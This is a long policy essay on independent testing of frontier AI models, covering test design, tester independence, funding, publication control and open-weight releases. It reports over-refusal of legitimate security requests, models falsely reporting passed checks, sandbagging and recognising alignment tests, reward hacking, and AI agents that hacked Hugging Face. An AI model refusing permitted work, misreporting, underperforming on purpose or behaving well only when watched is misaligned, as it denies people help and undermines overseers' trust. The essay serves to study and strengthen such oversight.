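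Safeguards also get in the way of people defending their own systems. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,390 interactions from a contest in which student teams defended live systems. Every request was legitimate, yet 12.2% of the conversations ended in outright refusal, rising to 43.8% for work on making systems more secure. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. A test that counts every refusal as a success would reward a developer for refusing these requests. The test's designer has to decide how many defenders a safeguard may turn away for each attacker it stops, and should measure both.

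### Deception of the developer

Testing for deception involves most of the same steps, but nearly all are harder. Testers can observe whether a model takes over a network, but calling a false statement deceptive usually implies something about why the model made it. If a model reports that its code passed every check when it never ran them, it may have been trying to mislead, or it may have produced the kind of sentence that normally follows finished code. Testers can read the model's intermediate reasoning, but that text may leave out what led to the answer. People also disagree about whether a model can intend anything.

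A test-writer could avoid that dispute by counting every false report that would mislead the developer, whatever its cause. The count would include honest mistakes, but those also cause problems for a developer who relies on them. The resulting number would be much less useful to someone mainly worried about a model with secret plans than to someone worried about unreliable work.

The number also depends heavily on the scenario. Suppose a model lies about its work in 20% of trials in which it has failed a task and faces replacement, but in only 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks. A tester could report either rate accurately. Someone who ran 1,000 ordinary tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no lies, yet a developer that ran a million a day would receive about 100 false reports daily. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it. That exclusion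 is reasonable for counting real incidents, but it would be a poor rule for predicting them.

When testing a model's hacking ability, a tester should push it as hard as possible, because real attackers will. Pushing harder does not necessarily improve a test for deception. A tester who keeps adding threats until the model lies may learn only that it lies under pressure that no developer would apply. There is also no obvious comparison group. A tester could compare the model with its predecessor or with a human employee, but neither comparison would show how much deception is acceptable.

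A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a set of recommendations, describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo set up situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these trials, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions.

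We would expect these results from an honest model, but also from one that behaves honestly only when it thinks someone is checking. Testers could not tell the two apart by repeating the same trials, even a thousand times. They would need more convincing scenarios, or records of what the model does in ordinary work. OpenAI's recommendations do not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, so a law that required only a "deception test" would leave that decision to the tester.

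### A broad screen, then experts

Testers cannot run something like Zero Energy on every model for every danger. In 2024, Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run fast, automated tests that covered many dangers and erred towards false alarms rather than missed problems. Any model these tests flagged would then get a more thorough test, probably led by human experts.

Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a screen catches 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. On average, it sends the experts 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 dangerous models and 0.20 × 95 = 19 safe ones. So about 19 of the 24 models they examine, or roughly four in five, are safe, even though the screen works quite well. The table compares this screen with a stricter one, which is harder to pass, and a laxer one. All the numbers are invented.

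| Screen | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Total sent to experts | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 40% | 4.95 | 38 | About 43 | 0.05 |
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly flags 20% | 4.75 | 19 | About 24 | 0.25 |
| Laxer: catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 4.75 | About 9 | 1 |

The fractions are averages, so the original screen would miss one dangerous model in every four groups of 100. Replacing the laxer screen with the original one sends 19 more safe models to the experts for each extra dangerous model caught. Replacing the original with the stricter screen sends 95 more safe models for each extra dangerous one caught. That may still be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but probably not if it is a wave of phishing emails.

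If the screen is too strict, developers of safe models pay for extra tests and may have to delay their releases, which also makes their customers wait. This is harder on a small company with one model than on a large one with several. A screen that is too lax harms people who had no say in how strict it was. Anthropic wanted a screen that missed few dangers and tests that small companies could afford. Past a certain point, improving one of these makes the other worse unless the screen gets better or someone else pays.

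A stricter screen can make the whole system worse. If the testers have a fixed number of staff, examining 43 models instead of 24 leaves them just over half as much time for each. Suppose they then recognise 85% of the dangerous models they examine, down from 95%. The two stages together would catch about 4.2 dangerous models instead of 4.5, even though the screen alone would catch more.

The 95% catch rate may also be hard to maintain. A fast screen usually has a small token budget, which McFadyen and colleagues found can understate the abilities of newer models in particular. A model that deliberately underperforms on the screen would never reach the experts. AISI has its own system of progressively heavier tests, and it considers how far the lighter tests can substitute for the heavier ones an open question. Since companies would run Anthropic's first stage themselves, a careless company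 could keep its model away from outside experts. Regulators could check the screens by having companies run them on older models that experts had already found dangerous.

### How much testing is proportionate

European regulators have a legal reason to care about these costs, because EU law requires their demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office to explain what this could mean for tests of AI models. To be proportionate, a test must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

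A suitable test provides at least a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for judging this:

- Realistic: the test reflects conditions in the world, such as incomplete information and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
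- Specific: it measures something that matters to the particular risk.
- Rigorous: it follows sound measurement practice, so that the results are valid and reliable.

Zero Energy was sensitive enough to separate the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. It will be less sensitive with their successors, because a success rate of 100% leaves no room for improvement, but testers could still compare time and cost.

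A test is necessary if no other test would be at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and any intrusion into the developer's business. Balancing then means judging whether the information is worth that burden, given the developer's capacity and the current estimate of the model's risk.

The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in openly published software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, tells the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. Because this makes the task so easy, failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work, and CyberGym covers more flaws but is the most expensive. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk. This sequence is sensible as long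 as HonestCyberEval gives the model enough time to perform at its best.

The criteria make disagreements easier to locate but don't settle them. Nobody has yet determined the minimum amount of information a suitable test must provide, and Mougan and colleagues say the final balance requires a "normative judgment". They also advise considering a developer's size, but a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large company's, so size is a better reason to subsidise a test than to skip it. Their advice to ask how far a developer's constraints are self-inflicted is more convincing. A company that leaves only three days for testing before a release should not be able to call a two-week test disproportionate.

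### Using a developer's advice

OpenAI recommends that testers first state the claim they want to support. They might want to find the most a model can do, compare several models, or learn whether safeguards withstand an attack. Each purpose may call for a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. For example, a harness that suits a fair comparison may leave out features that one model needs to do its best.

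Testers should also check for five problems that could distort the result. The model might refuse the task or deliberately underperform (sandbagging), or the answers might have been in its training data. The task might be broken, for instance because a file is missing. Or the model might get credit through a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR stopped counting such successes, its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

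Testers need the developer's help with much of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking tests when the harness preserved important information from earlier in the task, and an outsider who didn't know this could easily have underestimated the model. Developers also know what they trained the model on and which hidden filters might be causing refusals. A developer's advice is fairly credible when it makes a model look more dangerous, because it usually goes against the developer's interest in releasing it on time.

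A company's advice on testing needs more checking when it would make the company's own model look safer. OpenAI, for instance, warns that tests of safeguards can exaggerate a problem if they assume an attacker with too large a budget. This is true, but a company about to release a model should not decide what budget the tests assume. It also should not have the final say on the threshold or on which successes count as cheating.

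OpenAI asks outside testers to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding product, which is reasonable because many customers will use them that way. It also offers the open-source Codex CLI as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Rival models might do worse in software that OpenAI built, so testers who use it for comparisons should repeat them in a harness OpenAI didn't build and publish both sets of results.

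AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and an outline of its report before it gets access to a model, but leaves the final prompts and settings open. A developer can then help the tester get the best performance out of the model without changing what counts as success. If the developer objects to the scoring after seeing the result, the tester can rerun the test under the developer's proposed rules, but should also publish the original result.

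## Making the testers independent

The AI Security Institute can refuse to let a developer rewrite its scoring rules partly because the British government pays its staff. Private testers have less room to refuse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that testers tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A tester worried about losing access can soften a report without lying and without readers knowing, by changing "alarming" to "notable" in a draft or by leaving a doubtful result for the next report.

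*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the testers can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence. That influence may come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Testers also need to be able to repeat their tests and keep working from one year to the next. A testing programme can lose this independence at several points, starting when its organiser chooses which testers to admit.

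### Who qualifies

California has written the most detailed rules so far. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 lets an organisation become a designated IVO by showing the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and to finish key work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

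Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, so a company can ignore the designated testers. In November, four experts advising Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory. They also recommended that the state license testers and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or expertise, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported.

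Shares in the developer are the easiest conflict to handle. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would bar only lead auditors from owning shares and let others do so if they disclose them. Many AI experts own shares in the leading companies, and excluding them all might leave too few people to do the work. For similar reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. That exception is reasonable for one specialist checking one result, but not if most of the team needs it.

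A shared outlook is harder to handle than a financial interest, which people can sell or declare on a form. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology about "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The people who write about testing are also closely connected. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who both helped lead the work on the European risk list, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and a later paper on placing testers inside companies. Their co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain business if governments followed the paper's advice.

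None of this is improper, and it doesn't necessarily make testers lenient. Someone who left an AI laboratory because she feared losing control of AI may examine that danger more severely than her former colleagues would like. The more likely bias is that she never thinks to examine other dangers. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore designate testers for particular kinds of work, so that skill in hacking-related tests wouldn't qualify someone to judge an AI classroom tutor. They also suggest copying forensic laboratories, which slip test cases into routine work without telling the analysts. Hidden tests would expose careless testers, but they would reveal a shared blind spot only if someone from outside the testers' circle designed them.

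### Who pays

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, Tom's Guide reported. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture much more than its testing fee. Faculty may still do excellent work, but readers of a favourable report could not easily rule out that commercial interests had influenced it. One of the minimum conditions in the evaluators' open letter is that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatures, including that of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

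METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free access to their models and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. So even without payment, METR still depends on the companies for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

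Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Each company would pay a fee based on how much testing its products are likely to need. A separately governed administrator would choose the testers and pay them when they reach milestones, such as delivering the evidence. Testers would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original testers could veto its use.

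Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. It is a good precedent for the fee but not for the rest of the plan, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

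Cost is a weak objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a fairly thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. If five developers each had two such audits a year, the fund would need about $10 million, as much as the American government's testing centre receives. Each developer's share would be $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

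A more serious objection is that testers would now want to please the administrator. A government that disliked one company could use the fund to send it the harshest testers, or cut the fund's budget when the results became embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules oversee assignments, and that a publicly accountable body approve the budget. These protections seem worth having, though they work only if politicians respect them.

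A compulsory fund needs a law, but companies could start a voluntary one now. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to fund the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, although the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust. Anthropic recommended pooled or government funding in its June framework, three months before it agreed to pay Accenture directly. Anthropic could propose such a trust to the other developers that signed the White House accord.

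### Who picks the tester

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. If one agency would not give a package of risky mortgages the top grade, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the grades until the housing market collapsed. The agencies had a government designation, and SB 813 offers testers roughly the same thing. A licence therefore gives little protection if the developer still chooses among the licence holders.

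Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three testers has an 80% chance of finding it. These invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the rules.

| Rule | When the fault escapes notice | If the testers' mistakes are unrelated | If they all miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency picks one tester at random | That tester misses it | 20% | 20% |
| The developer tries all three and publishes the mildest report | At least one tester misses it | About 49% | 20% |
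| All three publish | All three miss it | 0.8% | 20% |

If the testers' mistakes are unrelated, shopping for a lenient tester more than doubles the chance that the fault escapes. The last column shows what could happen if every tester has the same training and worries. The developer gains nothing by shopping, but the public also learns no more from three reports than from one.

Anthropic's June framework proposes that government agencies rate testers on criteria fixed in advance, such as how rigorously they reason in public. Agencies could then assign top-rated testers to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Kalkar and colleagues propose that testers bid for each job by submitting a plan. The fund's administrator would check expertise and security before comparing prices, and would rotate the work or hold a competition if several testers qualified. A company could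 object to a tester who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not pick the replacement. California's panel asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself.

Choosing testers by lottery is harder to manipulate than choosing them by committee, but a lottery can assign a biologist to test for hacking. It would be better to decide who is competent to test for each danger on the list, then draw lots among them. This will not work well until more testers exist, because a draw between two organisations that trained together offers little protection. The ratings could also be unfair to testers, because if a developer removes the evidence from a tester's report, the tester's public reasoning will look weaker than it was.

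Public testers avoid some of these problems because civil servants do not depend on developers to renew their contracts. Anthropic says that a government agency should ideally be able to do the whole job and might eventually replace private evaluators. But public testers in Britain and the United States have mostly relied on voluntary agreements, so they also need developers to keep giving them access. Random assignment and public testing both require a law that obliges developers to admit whichever testers are sent.

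### What the tester can see

A tester who saw very little can truthfully report finding no evidence of danger. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers don't mistake such a report for a thorough one. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their January 2026 forecast of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
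|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with the system through an API, some documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
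| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works, while at AAL-4 they should be able to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. From AAL-3 upwards, they require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the model is, so a model audited at AAL-1 may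 be safer than one audited at AAL-2.

Testers inside a company can see how it monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, which they can't learn from an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at this kind of testing. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

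The OpenAI investigation also shows why testers need flexible schedules. The original plan allowed two days on site, but the researchers spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the records OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the plan, they would have had to base their findings on the incomplete records.

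In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take unresolved concerns to the company's board. They would start with the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and the alignment of the models. That makes sense for testers who can see internal systems, but it would give testers the best access for checking the dangers that already worry developers most.

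According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends embedding testers by comparing it to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. Working in the same office every day may also make testers more sympathetic to the staff they are judging. METR's embedded team is at least separate from the METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects, and those staff cannot see the team's work.

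Testers and developers will still disagree about what access is necessary. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions, and letting testers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. Anthropic's framework describes a stronger option, in which a government agency could act if the evaluator lacked enough time or access, for example by fining the developer or banning it from deploying further models until it fixes the problem. Such penalties would give developers a reason to schedule more than four or five days for testing.

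### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said the reason OpenAI gave was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

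In a public letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's new model designs, and said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a "pretext" for abandoning outside testers, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

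OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their letter mentioned, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that models should remain easy to monitor. In the statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI does not identify what the researchers shared or with whom.

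Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot properly publish, and the researchers may be right that they followed the working norms of the time. Either way, an OpenAI engineer who doesn't know what staff were allowed to share will probably tell the next tester less. OpenAI could reduce that damage without discussing the three people by publishing a general rule on what staff may tell testers.

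Other remedies would not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and California's panel would extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. A company still needs to be able to dismiss someone who actually leaks its secrets, so the rule about what staff may discuss should be in place before the tester arrives.

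### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the whole text. Both companies feared that testers would carry their secrets to rivals.

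Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms under which it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove only certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other testers have less freedom to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and testers in the first need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

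Anthropic says it reserves approval for new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This is understandable for a business with secrets to protect, but new testers are also the ones who most need to be invited back. Anthropic's own June framework says that evaluators should generally be free to publish, including about how the developer treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. A tester's freedom currently depends partly on the danger it examines, so the public can expect a freer report about AI that speeds up AI research, one of METR's subjects, than about biological weapons, which are on almost every list.

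It is hard to prove that testers softened their findings, because the harsher version usually stays in a private draft. The best evidence comes from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face hack. They acknowledged in it that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they wrote and edited the report. They also said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their admission confirms that even testers who take no payment face the pressure Bauer-Kahan described.

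Criticizing a developer doesn't always end a tester's access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that one catastrophic risk was very low, and Anthropic gave METR employee-level access later the same year. One example doesn't prove that criticism is safe for testers, especially since dropping the best-known tester would have attracted attention. METR (2026) also published two versions of the review, one covering the risk report as METR first received it and the other covering it as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and explained the differences. Any tester could do the same with little extra work, and readers could then see what changed after the developer responded.

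Redactions are harder to solve this way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy cuts to METR's report on the pace of the company's research. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also help others speed up. He may be right, but that would justify withholding them only from rival companies. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the body that oversees testers, and to a regulator or court if action was needed, while the public would get a shorter statement of the scope, result and limits.

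### Researchers nobody invited

Some researchers can test AI systems without a developer's invitation. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence. An organisation in that position can be blunt without risking its survival. Independent researchers can also test for dangers that no official list includes, as long as those dangers show up in a product they can use.

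Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that independent AI testers have less legal protection than people who look for flaws in ordinary software. The 2025 expert report for California's governor said that companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The report suggested a safe harbour to protect researchers who act in good faith from such penalties. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, so that criminals couldn't gain protection by calling themselves researchers.

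A safe harbour is easy to set up, and no official has to choose the testers. But the protection is weak if the developer decides who acted in good faith. Uninvited researchers also cannot see a model that a company uses only internally, so they would have learned of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only when the attack became public.

### Who checks the tester

When a disaster is rare, a bad tester's mistakes may not show for years, so someone has to examine the work itself. Kalkar and colleagues would give this job to the body that designates testers. It would review a random sample of evaluations, plus those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the tester would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. A tester with serious or repeated failures would stop getting new assignments and could lose its designation.

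Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke a tester's accreditation. The government would have to approve its standards. The PCAOB is a good model here because its job is to check auditors. It would be hard to find competent reviewers who don't come from the same small circle as the testers. The reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' fund could help by paying a team with a different background to repeat some evaluations from the start. If the two teams kept missing different things, comparing their results would reveal gaps in their testing that a review of either team's paperwork would not.

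### Independence and the list

Even a tester who passes every check may have had no say in what to test. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise to test AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. They conclude that taking part in an evaluation gives no authority over its design.

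The same is true of an auditor in Illinois. Even if the state chose her by lottery, paid her from a common fund and let her publish whatever she liked, she would still be judging a company by its own safety plan. If the plan didn't mention chatbots that encourage suicide, she could accurately report full compliance, and her independence would make the company's choice of dangers look more trustworthy than it was. Her independence would give people good reason to believe her results, but it couldn't supply the authority to decide which dangers mattered. She should therefore state at the top of her report who chose the dangers and which ones she would have added.

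## Testing models that anyone can download

Two models with the same score on a hacking test can pose very different risks if only one developer can act after release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two closed models. An order like that would do little about an open-weight model, because copies would already be on computers that neither the government nor the developer controls. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it couldn't add safeguards later or revoke anyone's access.

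Users can also remove the safeguards that come with an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers retrained the larger one until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general capabilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). An article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a benchmark on terrorist misuse in which modified open-weight models had almost no guardrails. Some models hardly need modifying. NIST reported that in the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

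A regulator that passes a closed model by mistake can therefore at least partly correct the mistake, but it can do little to correct the same mistake with an open-weight model. That is a good reason to want more certainty before an open release, even if both models face the same test.

### Raw capability or remaining risk

In an invented example, two models each carry out 60 of 100 simulated attacks when testers switch off their safeguards, and the regulator's limit is 20. When the safeguards are on, they block nine in ten of those attacks, so each model carries out only 6. The only difference is that people can download one of the models and remove its safeguards, which lets it carry out all 60 again.

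| What the rule measures | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability, with safeguards off | 60, fails | 60, fails |
| The model as released, with safeguards on | 6, passes | 6, passes |
| Remaining risk, counting what users can remove | 6, passes | 60, fails |

Testing both models as released would be the worst choice, because it gives the open model credit for safeguards that only well-meaning users will keep. The other two rules are defensible. A capability rule is simpler because nobody has to estimate how well the safeguards will hold up, but it would also block the closed model, even if its safeguards worked and its customers were mostly people protecting their own networks.

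A rule on remaining risk would let those customers have the closed model. An open model that could carry out only 15 of the attacks would pass under every rule in the table, so the rule isn't quite the ban on openness that developers of open models may call it. Their complaint gets stronger as models improve, because they have fewer ways to respond to a rising score than developers of closed models, who can add safeguards.

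The same thing can happen under a capability rule, depending on what the rule requires after a bad result. If a model that exceeds the limit must have request filters and account checks, both developers fail the same test, but only the closed one can add those safeguards and release its model. A legislature that wants to treat the two alike has to consider the remedy as well as the test.

A single trick, like the one AISI's experts found for GPT-5.5, could also push the closed model's score of 6 back towards 60 until the developer fixed the weakness. A closed model's safeguards may not restrain its developer either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), points out that the attack on Hugging Face came from closed models that OpenAI was running with reduced refusals. Under a remaining-risk rule, testers should therefore try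 as hard to get around a closed model's safeguards as they do to remove an open model's. They should also examine how the developer uses the model internally.

For some harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its user, it matters less that safeguards can be removed. Someone who downloads a model to do their accounts doesn't want it to deceive them, so they have no reason to remove a protection against deception. They may still weaken the protection by accident when they retrain the model, and the developer can't send a correction to every copy.

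### What to assume about the people who modify it

Modifying a model can greatly change its score. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers retrained it, it scored above human experts on those questions, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing a "reasonable range" of ways in which a malicious person could modify a model. What is reasonable depends mostly on the attacker's resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That is more than a lone extremist would be likely to have, but less than a government could have. Even when modified with those resources, gpt-oss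 mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" danger threshold.

Retraining a model like this takes so many resources that outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work, so OpenAI invited them to review its methods and results instead. METR, one of the reviewers, described its review as intentionally narrow (METR, 2025). Its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted.

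The review improved the tests. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated models' performance, and added training data closer to what that test measured. But METR considered one urgent request only partly met. It had asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High" risk, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. METR could therefore check OpenAI's measurements without knowing how much danger OpenAI would accept.

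METR also noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes the improved weights. A malicious person could start from that model and avoid most of the cost of retraining. Testers should therefore consider what a well-funded, innocent company might do, as well as what attackers can afford.

### Compared with what

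OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of its tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. In separate tests with SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much it added.

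How capable a model seems can depend on which models testers compare it with. Kimi K3 looks unremarkable next to the leading American models, which got much further in the same simulated attack. But it did better than GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, so it may have increased what people who rely on downloadable models can do.

Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, says its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This standard is flawed because a capability behind working safeguards is less available to criminals than one they can download. A fairer comparison would be with what an attacker can get, including modified versions of existing open models and whatever people can coax out of closed ones.

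A rule that compares new models with the latest ones also needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without anyone breaking the rule.

### Exemptions, stages and modified versions

Nearly everyone wants to exempt weak models from testing. Anthropic proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. The exemption should depend on what a model can do, but under Anthropic's June framework it also depends on what a company earns or spends. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little. It could stay below both financial thresholds and publish a very capable model untested.

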